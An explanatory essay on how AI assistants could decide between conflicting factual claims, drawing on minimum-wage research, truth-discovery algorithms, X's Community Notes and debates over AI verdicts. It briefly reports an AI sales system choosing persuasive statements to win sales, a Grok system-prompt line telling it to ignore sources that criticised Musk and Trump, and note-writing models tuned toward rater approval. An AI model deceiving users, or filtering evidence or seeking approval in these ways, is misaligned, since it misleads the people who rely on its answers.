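# Deciding automatically which of several conflicting factual claims is true, and why AI assistants cannot yet do it in general

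## What it takes to decide between conflicting claims

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer factual questions by drawing on many sources, which often contradict each other. The assistant then has to pick one, combine them or tell the user that they disagree. Adjudication means deciding which of several conflicting claims is true and saying so. Courts, scientific review panels and encyclopedia editors usually do it slowly, while an assistant does it in seconds. A claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false once its words are precise. "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" is a claim in this sense, but "the government should raise the minimum wage" is not.

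Suppose a user asks whether minimum wage laws reduce employment. The assistant searches the web and finds two reviews of the research. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, gathered the published American studies and found "a clear preponderance of negative estimates". Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, gathered 88 studies and concluded that most of them suggest "a fairly modest impact". Studies of a single law conflict too. In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage for workers at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael Reich, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, found higher pay and no fall in employment. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, put the loss at about 3.5 percent of jobs after two years. Dube (2026), in *Labor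 Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, got estimates scattered around zero. The user wants a yes or a no, but the assistant has found conflicting answers from professional economists who all worked from real data.

### Where an assistant's claims come from

Part of what an assistant tells the user comes from training. Its language model learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and what it learned about minimum wages is spread over billions of numerical weights, with no reliable record of which page each fact came from. That knowledge also stops at some date. Further training, in which people or other models grade the answers, changes how the model responds but doesn't add a record of its sources. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that learning by imitation led GPT-3, a model from 2020, to repeat common human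 misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

The rest comes from retrieval. The assistant turns the question into search queries, a search engine returns pages, and the model writes its answer with the text of those pages included in its input. Retrieved pages carry names and dates, so the assistant can tell the user who makes a claim and where, and the user can check the attribution. But retrieval can also introduce new conflicts, because the pages may contradict each other or what the model learned in training.

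To rule on the minimum wage, the assistant would have to know what each author measured, have some idea of how reliable each source is, meaning how often it is right on this kind of question, and know whether the sources are independent. Two sources are independent if, given the truth, an error in one makes an error in the other no more or less likely. Counting pages can easily give the wrong answer about independence. For example, the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that 79.3 percent of American papers estimate a negative effect on employment, but the figure comes from Neumark and Shirley, so Cato's page adds no evidence. Clemens and colleagues work separately from Dube, but both teams use the same two government datasets, so a flaw in either dataset could cause errors in both teams' results.

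### Kinds of conflict

Many contradictions can be resolved without deciding which claim is true. The simplest case is outdated information. A page from February 2024 gives $16 as the hourly minimum wage for Californian fast-food workers and a page from a few months later gives $20, and both were right when they were published. Research goes out of date too. In *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (July 2025), Clemens, Edwards and Meer estimated a relative fall in fast-food employment of 3.2 percent. The revised paper estimates the effects after one and two years separately, and its one-year figure is 3 percent in one dataset and 1.5 percent in the other. An assistant that notices the dates won't mistake the two versions for competing sources.

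Other claims conflict only because the question is ambiguous, as when a user asks which mountain is the biggest. Everest is the highest above sea level. Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller than Everest from base to summit, but most of it is under the sea, and its neighbour Mauna Loa has far more bulk than Everest. People who know these facts agree on them, so the disagreement ends once the user picks a meaning of "biggest".

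Differing definitions can also make claims seem to conflict, and they are harder to notice because each author has usually defined the terms with care, just not in the same way. In the two reviews of minimum wage research, Neumark and Shirley's main finding is about how many estimates are negative, while Dube and Zipperer's is about how large the estimates are. Dube and Zipperer use the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in the affected workers' pay. The median in their published studies is −0.13, which means that a law that raises these workers' pay by 10 percent reduces their employment by about 1.3 percent. The reviews also cover different pools of studies, since Dube and Zipperer's collection is not confined to the United States. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears because most studies can find job losses even if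 those losses are small.

Making a claim precise can resolve much of a disagreement, though not always all of it. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), a newsletter from a conservative think tank, describes a dispute between Dube and two other economists, David Neumark and Antonio Rodriguez-Lopez, that is partly about what to count. Dube measures employment relative to population, so that a state losing people for other reasons doesn't look as though its wage law destroyed jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez object that the law may itself drive people out, in which case dividing by population hides some of the job losses. Without the division, they find a much larger negative effect. Making the claim precise shows that the two sides measured different things, but it leaves open whether higher minimum wages make people move away, which is a factual question that a definition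 can't answer.

Other claims conflict because one of them is wrong. If a blog post stated that California's $20 minimum wage covers every worker in the state, more precise wording would only make the mistake clearer, and the text of the law would show that the claim is false.

Deliberate deception also leaves one side wrong, and the falsehood is likely to be harder to spot because somebody designed it to convince. Evans and colleagues give the example of an AI system that sells products and picks whichever statements are likely to lead to a sale. An assistant looking for facts about a product could retrieve those statements. But a source with an interest in the answer isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. CalMatters (2025), in a commentary on the fast-food law, described two rival institutes that issued opposite reports within five days of each other in September 2025, and remarked that the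 reports of Reich's centre at Berkeley always support the unions' side. That is a reason to read the reports closely, but it doesn't show which of them is mistaken.

Evidence can also leave informed people divided, as it does over California's fast-food law. Converting the rival results to the same unit doesn't close the gap. Dube estimates that the law raised fast-food pay by about 7 percent. If so, the 3.5 percent job loss that Clemens and colleagues found corresponds to an elasticity of roughly −0.5. That is outside the range of Dube's 32 specifications, each a particular choice of data, comparison and method, which run from −0.29 to +0.26. Using the 11 percent pay rise that Reich found instead gives about −0.3, which is still just outside the range.

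Nobody can observe California without the law, so each team has to build a stand-in for it from other places, and the result depends on how they build it. Dube's conventional comparison of the change in California with the change elsewhere gives an elasticity of −0.19, which shrinks to −0.04 when Dube gives more weight to places whose earlier employment moved as California's did. Timing may explain some of the gap between the teams' estimates, because one of Dube's two datasets stops at the end of 2024, while Clemens and colleagues find that the loss in that dataset grows from 1.5 percent after one year to about 3.5 percent after two. Clemens and colleagues returned to Dube's results in October 2026, in *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls* (2026). A synthetic control is a weighted blend of other places that imitates the one under study, and, as the title suggests, there are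 many ways to build one.

Economic theory doesn't settle the disagreement either. If employers compete for workers, a higher minimum wage leads them to employ less labour. If they have enough market power to underpay, a higher minimum wage can make workers stay longer without reducing employment. Consistent with this, Dube finds that far fewer workers left their employers after the law took effect.

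Even the state of expert opinion is in dispute. Brannon, in *Research on the Minimum Wage and Employment*, cites a 2015 University of Chicago survey of mostly elite economists in which a quarter rejected the idea that a minimum wage increase would reduce jobs and another 40 percent called the effect uncertain. Brannon thinks many economists have tried to foster the impression of a divided profession. Neumark and Shirley call it puzzling that economists cannot agree on what their own literature shows. An assistant that gives up on the evidence and relies on expert opinion instead must therefore decide between conflicting claims about what that opinion is.

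### Claims that a computer can check

The minimum wage question lacks ground truth, meaning a correct answer that rests on a check independent of the sources in dispute. Mathematics has such a check. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. No referee could read that much, but a day later the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct.

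The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions and how the proof met each:

1. The formal statement has to be the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not some other one that resembles it. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's wording and found an exact match.
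4. The proof has to be valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these programs come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, relative to set theory.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), a running log of the checks, records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

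Nobody had to trust Alpöge, weigh Alpöge's reputation against a sceptic's, or even understand the proof. Human judgement was needed only to agree that the formal statement captures what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and machines could then do the rest. Reaching that agreement is the same work of making a claim precise that settles which mountain is biggest.

A contested claim is one that some sources assert and others deny, and that currently can't be settled by any check both sides accept. Some of these claims will become checkable later, when an archive opens or a predicted date passes. A claim about the effect of a wage law may never be, because checking it would require knowing what would have happened without the law. Researchers who test AI systems need correct answers to score against, and when they have no independent check, they often use human judgements and call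 those "ground truth" too. A high score on such a test shows that the system agrees with the people who supplied the answers.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Evans and colleagues separate two virtues that everyday speech runs together. A system is truthful if, for every statement S, the system states S only if S is true. It is honest if it states S only if it believes S. A third property connects them: a system is undeluded if it believes S only if S is true. In symbols:

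- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but a system can be honest and still say false things. An assistant whose training ended in February 2024 might honestly tell a Californian fast-food worker that the legal minimum wage is $16, which is outdated. A system that never states anything also meets the definitions of truthfulness and honesty, so neither property is of much use unless the system answers questions.

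Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI. Testing honesty requires knowing what a system believes, and it is unclear whether "belief" applies to many systems. Rewarding honesty could also backfire, because when false statements bring a reward, an honest system has an incentive to come to believe them. Truthfulness can be tested without a theory of belief, by comparing the statement with the world. On contested claims, however, nobody can make that comparison to everyone's satisfaction. Evans and colleagues concede that "nobody has full knowledge of what's true" and fall back on a weaker rule against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

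Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that prove correct. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the statements it makes with 70 percent confidence are true, and the same holds at every other level. This lets it take a position without pretending to be certain. It could tell the user that California's law probably led to some job losses, and how probable it thinks that is. But good calibration doesn't guarantee useful answers. An assistant that gave "yes" a 50 percent chance on every yes-or-no question would be perfectly calibrated on a test where half the answers were yes, but it wouldn't help anyone decide between them. Measuring calibration also requires finding out which statements were true, so good calibration on questions with known answers is only indirect evidence about disputes that nobody has resolved.

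There are three competing views on what an assistant should do with a claim like the one about minimum wages. Some computer scientists hold that a program can compute the truth from patterns of agreement, using truth discovery algorithms that jointly estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable. Others want a capable assistant to weigh the evidence itself and give a verdict. A third, more modest view is that an assistant should commit only to reporting contested claims faithfully, telling the user who asserts what and on what grounds, without settling them. These views differ on whether a program can identify the true claim from reports alone, whether language models rely on the right sources, how accurate their verdicts are on unresolved disputes, and whether describing the disagreement helps a user who wants an answer.

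## The view that truth can be computed from agreement among sources

If a program could find the true claim just by checking which sources agree, it could work from only a list of who claims what, without understanding the subject. Nobody would have to supply correct answers in advance or choose an authority to trust, and the same program could handle flight times, book authors and doctors' diagnoses. Researchers have been building such programs since the 1970s, and X (formerly Twitter) uses one to choose which corrections readers see.

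### Counting votes

The case for trusting agreement goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published the jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that n sources, where n is odd, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and they are independent. The probability that exactly k of them are right is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k sources out of n. Adding this up for every k greater than n/2 gives the probability that the majority is right.

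If eleven independent sources are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 such sources, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, and the probability approaches certainty as the number of sources grows.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that sources are independent and are right more often than not. If eleven independent sources are each right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time, and adding more sources lowers that figure. If ten of the eleven copy their answer from the other one, and that one is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is also right 60 percent of the time.

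### From counting votes to weighting them

Real sources, unlike Condorcet's, are not equally reliable, so a program that knew how reliable each one was could do better than counting them. For independent sources and a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives each source a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the source is right, and picks the answer with the larger total weight. A source that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. The better source therefore outweighs five of the weaker ones combined, but not six.

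A claim made by a minority of sources can therefore win. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which two sources name Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace and a third names Hawaii. Majority voting picks Kenya, while a method that gives the third source enough weight picks Hawaii. It is hard to know which source deserves the weight. In the survey's table of six politicians' birthplaces, the source that names Hawaii and one of the two that name Kenya have identical records of agreement with the others, so a program would need more questions or outside knowledge to tell them apart.

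Truth discovery algorithms calculate how much weight to give each source from the claims themselves. A source counts as reliable if its claims are believable, which depends in turn on how reliable the sources making them are. This is circular, but a program can start by guessing how reliable each source is, use those guesses to score the claims, use the claim scores to re-score the sources, and repeat until the scores stop changing.

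*Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Four workers, s, t, u and v, label two pictures. For the first picture, s answers f, t answers g, and u and v don't answer. For the second, s answers h, and t, u and v all answer i.

Voting gives each label one point for every worker who chose it, so f, g and h get 1 and i gets 3. It picks i for the second picture, but the first is a tie.

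The Sums algorithm, which its inventors adapted from a method for ranking web pages, gives every worker a trust score and every label a belief score. All scores start at 1/2, and each round has three steps:

1. Each worker's trust score becomes the sum of the belief scores of the labels that worker gave.
2. Each label's belief score becomes the sum of the new trust scores of the workers who gave it.
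3. The program divides all trust scores by the highest trust score, and all belief scores by the highest belief score, so that they don't grow without limit.

In the first round, s and t each gave two labels worth 1/2, so each gets a trust score of 1, while u and v get 1/2. Labels f, g and h then score 1 each, and i scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. Dividing by the highest belief score leaves i with 1 and the others with 1/2. In the second round, s gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 but t gets 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, because one of t's labels is now worth more. From there s keeps falling behind:

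| After round | s | t | u and v | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Final | 0 | 1 | √2/2 ≈ 0.71 | 0 | √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 | 0 | 1 |

The final scores break the tie in favor of g over f, because t had support on the second picture and s had none. The method has used answers to one question as evidence about another, which Voting can't do. Even though s lost only one vote, its score is zero because nobody shares a label with it. Before the division in step 3, s's score therefore only doubles each round, while the scores of t, u and v eventually grow by a factor of about 3.4. Singleton and Booth use such scores only to rank sources and claims, not as probabilities. They also prove that no method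 can satisfy every requirement in a certain reasonable-looking set.

### Estimating how each source goes wrong

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had already found a way to get actual probabilities. Their 1979 paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, deals with doctors who assess the same patients and disagree, when nobody knows the right answer for any patient. Dawid and Skene gave each doctor a table of error rates instead of a single score. For patients who are really unfit for an anaesthetic, say, the table shows how often the doctor records "unfit" and how often "fit", and it does the same for patients who are really fit. The method runs as follows:

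1. Make a first guess at the answers. If three of four doctors call a patient unfit, start with a 75 percent probability that the patient is unfit.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct, and use them to estimate each doctor's error rates and how common unfit patients are.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probabilities for every patient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

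Step 3 is an application of Bayes' theorem. Suppose one doctor calls 80 percent of unfit patients unfit, and 10 percent of fit ones. When this doctor says "unfit", the odds that the patient is unfit go up by a factor of 8. A second, more cautious doctor calls 90 percent of unfit patients unfit, but also 60 percent of fit ones. If the second doctor calls the same patient fit, the odds go down by a factor of 4, because this doctor says "fit" for 10 percent of unfit patients and 40 percent of fit ones. If the odds started even, they are now 2 to 1 that the patient is unfit, a probability of two in three, whereas majority voting would give a tie.

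Separate error rates also help when a question has several right answers. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of the cast of a Harry Potter film. IMDb lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint. Netflix lists only Radcliffe. An invented site, BadSource.com, lists Radcliffe, Watson and, wrongly, Johnny Depp. Grint and Depp have one vote each, so any threshold that admits Grint also admits Depp.

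A single accuracy score doesn't help either, because Netflix and BadSource.com each get half of the four names right, counting an omission as a denial. But Netflix only leaves out real cast members, while BadSource.com also adds a false one. A program that accounts for this difference can accept a name that only Netflix gives and treat one that only BadSource.com gives as doubtful. It can also count IMDb's omission of Depp as evidence against Depp. Zhao and colleagues' method, the Latent Truth Model, estimates how often each source omits true claims and adds false ones, along with which claims are true, without being given any correct answers.

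### TruthFinder, copying and the web

TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2008, brought the idea to conflicting websites. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, set out its formulas. Each source s has a trust score T(s) between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that one of its claims is true. If the sources behind a claim v make mistakes independently, the probability that all of them are wrong is the product of their values of 1 − T(s). TruthFinder takes the logarithm of that product:

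σ(v) = −Σ ln(1 − T(s)), summed over the sources that make the claim

Two sources with a trust score of 0.8 are both wrong with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which gives σ = 3.22. A single source with a trust score of 0.95 is wrong with a probability of 0.05, which gives σ = 3.00, so the claim backed by the two weaker sources scores slightly higher. TruthFinder then adds to a claim's score for similar claims, so that a website listing two of a book's three authors lends some support to one that lists all three. It converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1, sets each source's new trust score to the average confidence of its claims, and repeats the calculation.

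Multiplying the probabilities makes sense only if the sources are independent, and websites often copy from each other. TruthFinder reduces all its scores to allow for this, but it doesn't work out which sites copied from which. Waguih and Berti-Équille give an example in which four sources name the employers of four database researchers. One source is right about all four, but two others agree on a wrong employer for one of the researchers. TruthFinder gets only one researcher's employer right, while Depen, an algorithm that estimates whether sources depend on each other, gets three right.

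Depen comes from *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), by Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava. They reasoned that sources that share correct answers may both be accurate, but sources that share an unusual mistake have probably copied. Suppose two sources each get 80 percent of their answers right, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, both are right 64 percent of the time, and both give the same wrong answer 0.4 percent of the time. If one copies four in five of its answers from the other, those figures become 76.8 percent and about 16 percent. A shared correct answer therefore raises the odds of copying by a factor of 1.2, while a shared mistake raises them by a factor of about 40.

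A program can't identify a shared mistake without an estimate of what is true, so Depen repeatedly estimates truth, reliability and copying together, and gives less weight to votes that are probably copies. This lets it discount pages like the Cato Institute's, which took its minimum wage figure from Neumark and Shirley.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), by Dong and colleagues at Google, applied this kind of reasoning to much of the web. The researchers scored pages by how many of their factual statements were correct, whereas search engines had mostly judged pages by how many other pages linked to them. Their software turned text into simple statements with a subject, a property and a value, such as a person, "nationality" and a country. A false statement in the resulting database could come from the page itself or from the software misreading the page. The researchers' model therefore jointly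 estimated whether the page made the statement and whether the statement was true. If several extraction programs found the same statement on a page, the page probably did make it.

The team used 2.8 billion extracted facts to score 119 million web pages. The scores differed considerably from those based on links. Fourteen of fifteen celebrity gossip sites ranked in the top 15 percent of websites by links, but all fifteen fell in the bottom half for accuracy. This is a good argument for the approach, since popularity is a poor sign of reliability and the program's scores reflected that without anyone grading the sites by hand.

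### How well the algorithms worked

By 2014 there were enough algorithms to hold a contest. Waguih and Berti-Équille ran twelve of them on 9,120 artificial datasets and five real ones. No algorithm was consistently the best. On the names of book authors, plain majority voting already reached a precision of 0.98, precision being the share of accepted values that were correct. The other four real datasets each had a different winner:

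| Dataset | Majority voting | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Flight times and gates | 0.8205 | Accu, 0.9111 |
| City populations | 0.8206 | AccuNoDep, 0.8538 |
| Biographical details | 0.7068 | 2-Estimates, 0.7091 |
| Weather | 0.6305 | TruthFinder, 0.6443 |

Across all five datasets, the best algorithm beat majority voting by an average of only 3.2 percentage points, and usually took far longer to run. Defenders of the approach can point to the flight data, where Accu halved the share of wrong answers. That gain came from allowing for sources that copy each other, since AccuNoDep, the same method without that allowance, scored only 0.7915. On the weather data, however, allowing for copying lowered the score from 0.6442 to 0.5231. Waguih and Berti-Équille attribute this to the similarity of weather readings, which differ so little that near-matches between them are uninformative. Anyone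 using these methods would have to know in advance which kind of data they had. In artificial datasets where most sources were unreliable and each question had only a few competing answers, no algorithm did significantly better than random guessing.

Those results are now more than a decade old, but later reviews didn't name a best method either. Li and colleagues sorted the methods into three families. The first applies simple scoring rules repeatedly, as Sums does. The second finds the set of answers that minimises the total distance between the answers and the sources' claims, giving more weight to reliable sources. The third, which includes the Latent Truth Model, describes how true and false claims arise and infers the most probable truth. Li and colleagues didn't rank the families, and they pointed out that all three tend to end up with similar calculations.

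In 2024 Wang, Zhang and colleagues published another review, also called *A Survey on Truth Discovery*. They credited researchers with progress on estimating source reliability and on sparse data, where most sources answer only a few questions, but they listed more problems that remained open. Most methods still assumed that sources were independent, although sources on the web and social media usually depend on each other. Iterative methods could settle on an answer that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. Most methods also needed tidy tables as input, while most information comes as ordinary text. An assistant that reads two reviews of minimum wage research faces this last problem, because somebody has to decide whether "mostly negative" and "fairly modest" are competing answers to one question before a program can count the votes.

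### Community Notes

The best-known system that relies on agreement today is X's Community Notes. Volunteer contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm decides which notes to show to everyone. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues from the team that built the system explain that in their 2021 pilot, a note needed helpful ratings from 84 percent of its raters. Such a rule favours whichever political camp has more raters.

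The team replaced it with an algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. This approach, known as bridging, addresses the problem of correlated errors. Raters who share a political outlook may all like the same false note, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent judges would. When raters with opposite outlooks both like a note, a shared outlook can't explain their agreement.

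Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the core of the algorithm. It converts ratings into numbers, with 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and models the rating that user u gives to note n as

r(u, n) = μ + h(u) + i(n) + f(u) · g(n)

- μ is the overall mean, a baseline for all ratings.
- h(u) is the rater term. It is high for people who rate most notes as helpful, whatever the notes contain.
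- i(n) is the note term, which captures how helpful people find the note once the other terms have accounted for everything they can.
- f(u) · g(n) is the product of two viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note. It is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions.

The program finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values so that a few ratings don't have too much influence. It calculates the viewpoint factors from who has agreed with whom in the past, without being given labels for who is on the left or the right.

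Only the note term counts towards publication. A note with i(n) of at least 0.4 gets the status Helpful and appears under the post. A note with i(n) below −0.05 gets the status Not Helpful, and notes in between stay hidden from ordinary readers. The live system has further rules, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings before it can become Helpful.

Two hypothetical notes show how this differs from counting votes. Suppose μ is 0.2, the rater terms are 0, and the raters fall into two camps with viewpoint factors of +0.9 and −0.9. Note A has a note term of 0.5 and a viewpoint factor of 0, so both camps rate it 0.7 on average. Note B has a note term of 0.1 and a viewpoint factor of 0.6. The model predicts 0.84 for the first camp and −0.24 for the second, which in practice means "not helpful". If nine in ten of B's raters come from the first camp, B's predicted average is 0.73, higher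 than A's. But the algorithm publishes A and holds back B, because B's popularity comes almost entirely from one side.

The note term measures perceived helpfulness, not truth. Jay Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, argues that the two go together, because people who have disagreed substantially tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. There is some evidence for this in a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. But the study covers only one subject and leaves open how many accurate notes never appeared. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme, accepts that some accurate notes won't appear. Coleman doubts that there is a point in showing a correct note that isn't going to inform people, since readers who find it unfair may lose trust in the system. The team also avoids the term "fact check".

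Fortune (2025) reported a study in which more than 90 percent of Community Notes were never published. Those that were published took 14 days on average in 2025, down from over 100 days in 2022. Notes can fail for lack of ratings as well as disagreement. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the programme's own team, reports that 54 percent of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, so they had little chance of being published. Among notes by human writers that had enough ratings or a final status, only 10.4 percent were rated Helpful.

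AI now writes many of the notes. Since September 2025 outside developers have been able to run AI programs that propose notes, although human contributors still rate them and the same algorithm still decides which ones are shown. In February 2026 X added collaborative notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how X's AI model Grok drafts these notes and then revises them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. The news site Indicator put the AI share of Helpful notes at 11 percent in December 2025 and about 18 percent in early January. It also found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

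The largest AI writer belongs to the Community Notes team and uses versions of Grok. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it proposed 41 percent of all notes and wrote 52 percent of the Helpful ones. It also made the system quicker, because it was first on 60 percent of the posts that received notes from both it and other writers. The daily number of Helpful notes from all writers rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a Helpful note in June, 42 percent had only AI-written notes and 30 percent had only human ones.

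AI-written notes do better than human ones by one measure and about the same by another. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think tank's study of seven months of data, found that 18.0 percent of AI notes became Helpful, more than double the human rate. Columbia Journalism Review found that, among notes that had received a rating, AI notes were judged helpful about as often as human ones. Both findings can be right if AI notes are more likely to receive a rating. That is plausible because X's AI writers choose from lists of posts on which users have asked for a note or questioned a claim, and those posts tend to have large audiences.

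Neither figure measures accuracy. X's own note writer uses a version of Grok that the team trained on what contributors had previously found helpful. Another model then rejects drafts that contributors are unlikely to approve, and a third component deletes notes whose first ratings are poor. This process produces accurate notes if contributors approve of accurate notes, but if contributors on both sides share a misconception, it will favour notes that fit it.

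The raters may also have become less independent. Since September 2022 contributors have earned the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final outcome, which gives them a reason to guess what others will say. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent after this change. Among 1,202 people active both before and after it, the correlation between a rater's ratings and the match of viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53. They take this as a sign that minority raters were drifting towards the majority. The programme's public launch in the United States came at about the same time, so the new rule may not be the only cause. If they are right, the programme's own rules produced some of the agreement that the algorithm now finds.

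Bridging works best on narrow, concrete points. Baxter's example is a note that a video shows a bombing from two years ago, not the current conflict, which people on any side can accept. If no note appeals to raters who usually disagree, X shows none. On California's fast-food law, both camps could probably support a note that the $20 minimum wage applies only to large chains. They probably couldn't agree on a note about whether the law cost jobs, so readers who wanted to know would see no note.

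## The view that a capable assistant should weigh the evidence and give a verdict

An assistant could weigh the evidence itself and tell the user which claim is more likely to be true, without waiting for opposing camps to agree, even if some people will reject the verdict.

### The case for verdicts

People usually ask a factual question because they want to know the answer. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism may be deciding whether to vaccinate a child. If the assistant only lists who says what, the parent has to weigh the evidence, probably with less time and background knowledge than the assistant has.

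Many claims that people call contested are well settled. Large studies in several countries have found no link between vaccines and autism, although some people still assert one. An assistant that presented the two claims as equally supported would create a false balance.

Declining to judge also helps anyone who manufactures doubt. In 1969, five years after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The company only had to keep the question looking open, without showing that cigarettes were safe. An assistant that reported both sides without judging them would have helped it do that.

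Elon Musk is the best-known developer to promise verdicts. In 2023 he announced TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. The plan grew into xAI and its assistant Grok, and Musk promised "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". Columbia Journalism Review reported that xAI advertised Grok 3, released in February 2025, as "maximally truth-seeking". According to the United Nations University's *Grok 3’s Brush with Censorship*, the model was supposed to answer controversial questions that other systems might avoid. Some academic researchers share this hope more cautiously. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) want to combine human and AI judgements "to move closer to truth in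 contested domains".

In *AI Shouldn't Decide What's True*, Bailey and Schneider (2023) objected to Musk's plan. They argued that a search engine gives users a list of websites to evaluate, while a chatbot gives them a few paragraphs and less opportunity to reach their own conclusions. They also held that knowledge requires a transparent justification, which nobody can get by inspecting a model's billions of parameters. Assistants that cite web pages now meet part of this objection, because users can open the pages, but the citations don't show how the model weighed those pages.

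Bailey and Schneider also warned that a company could build a model that follows an ideological line. In February 2025 X users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt, the text that a developer puts before every conversation. Under the instruction, Grok was to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, the company's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said that the system was working as it should because xAI keeps its prompts open. That is a fair defence of open prompts, but users cannot find a bias that enters during training by reading the prompt. And if Babuschkin is right about the cause, one employee could change which evidence Grok used for its verdicts by adding a single line.

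### The argument from capability

Defenders of verdicts can point to how capable the models have become. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists, with answers that were easy to verify but hard to guess. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution but no human hints, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search, each model solved 46.

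Astra's score was lower at first because the team had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts again, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's, so trusting the experts over the model would have given the wrong answer each time.

So a model's verdict can be better than an expert's. But in these disagreements the experts could go back over the calculation, find the mistake and accept the correction, which usually isn't possible in disputes over contested claims. Nobody had to decide whether the physicist or the model was the more reliable source. Chandra and colleagues deliberately chose problems of this sort. They point out that a calculation with a verifiable answer comes late in scientific work, after researchers have built a theory, asked the right question about it and turned that question into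 a calculation.

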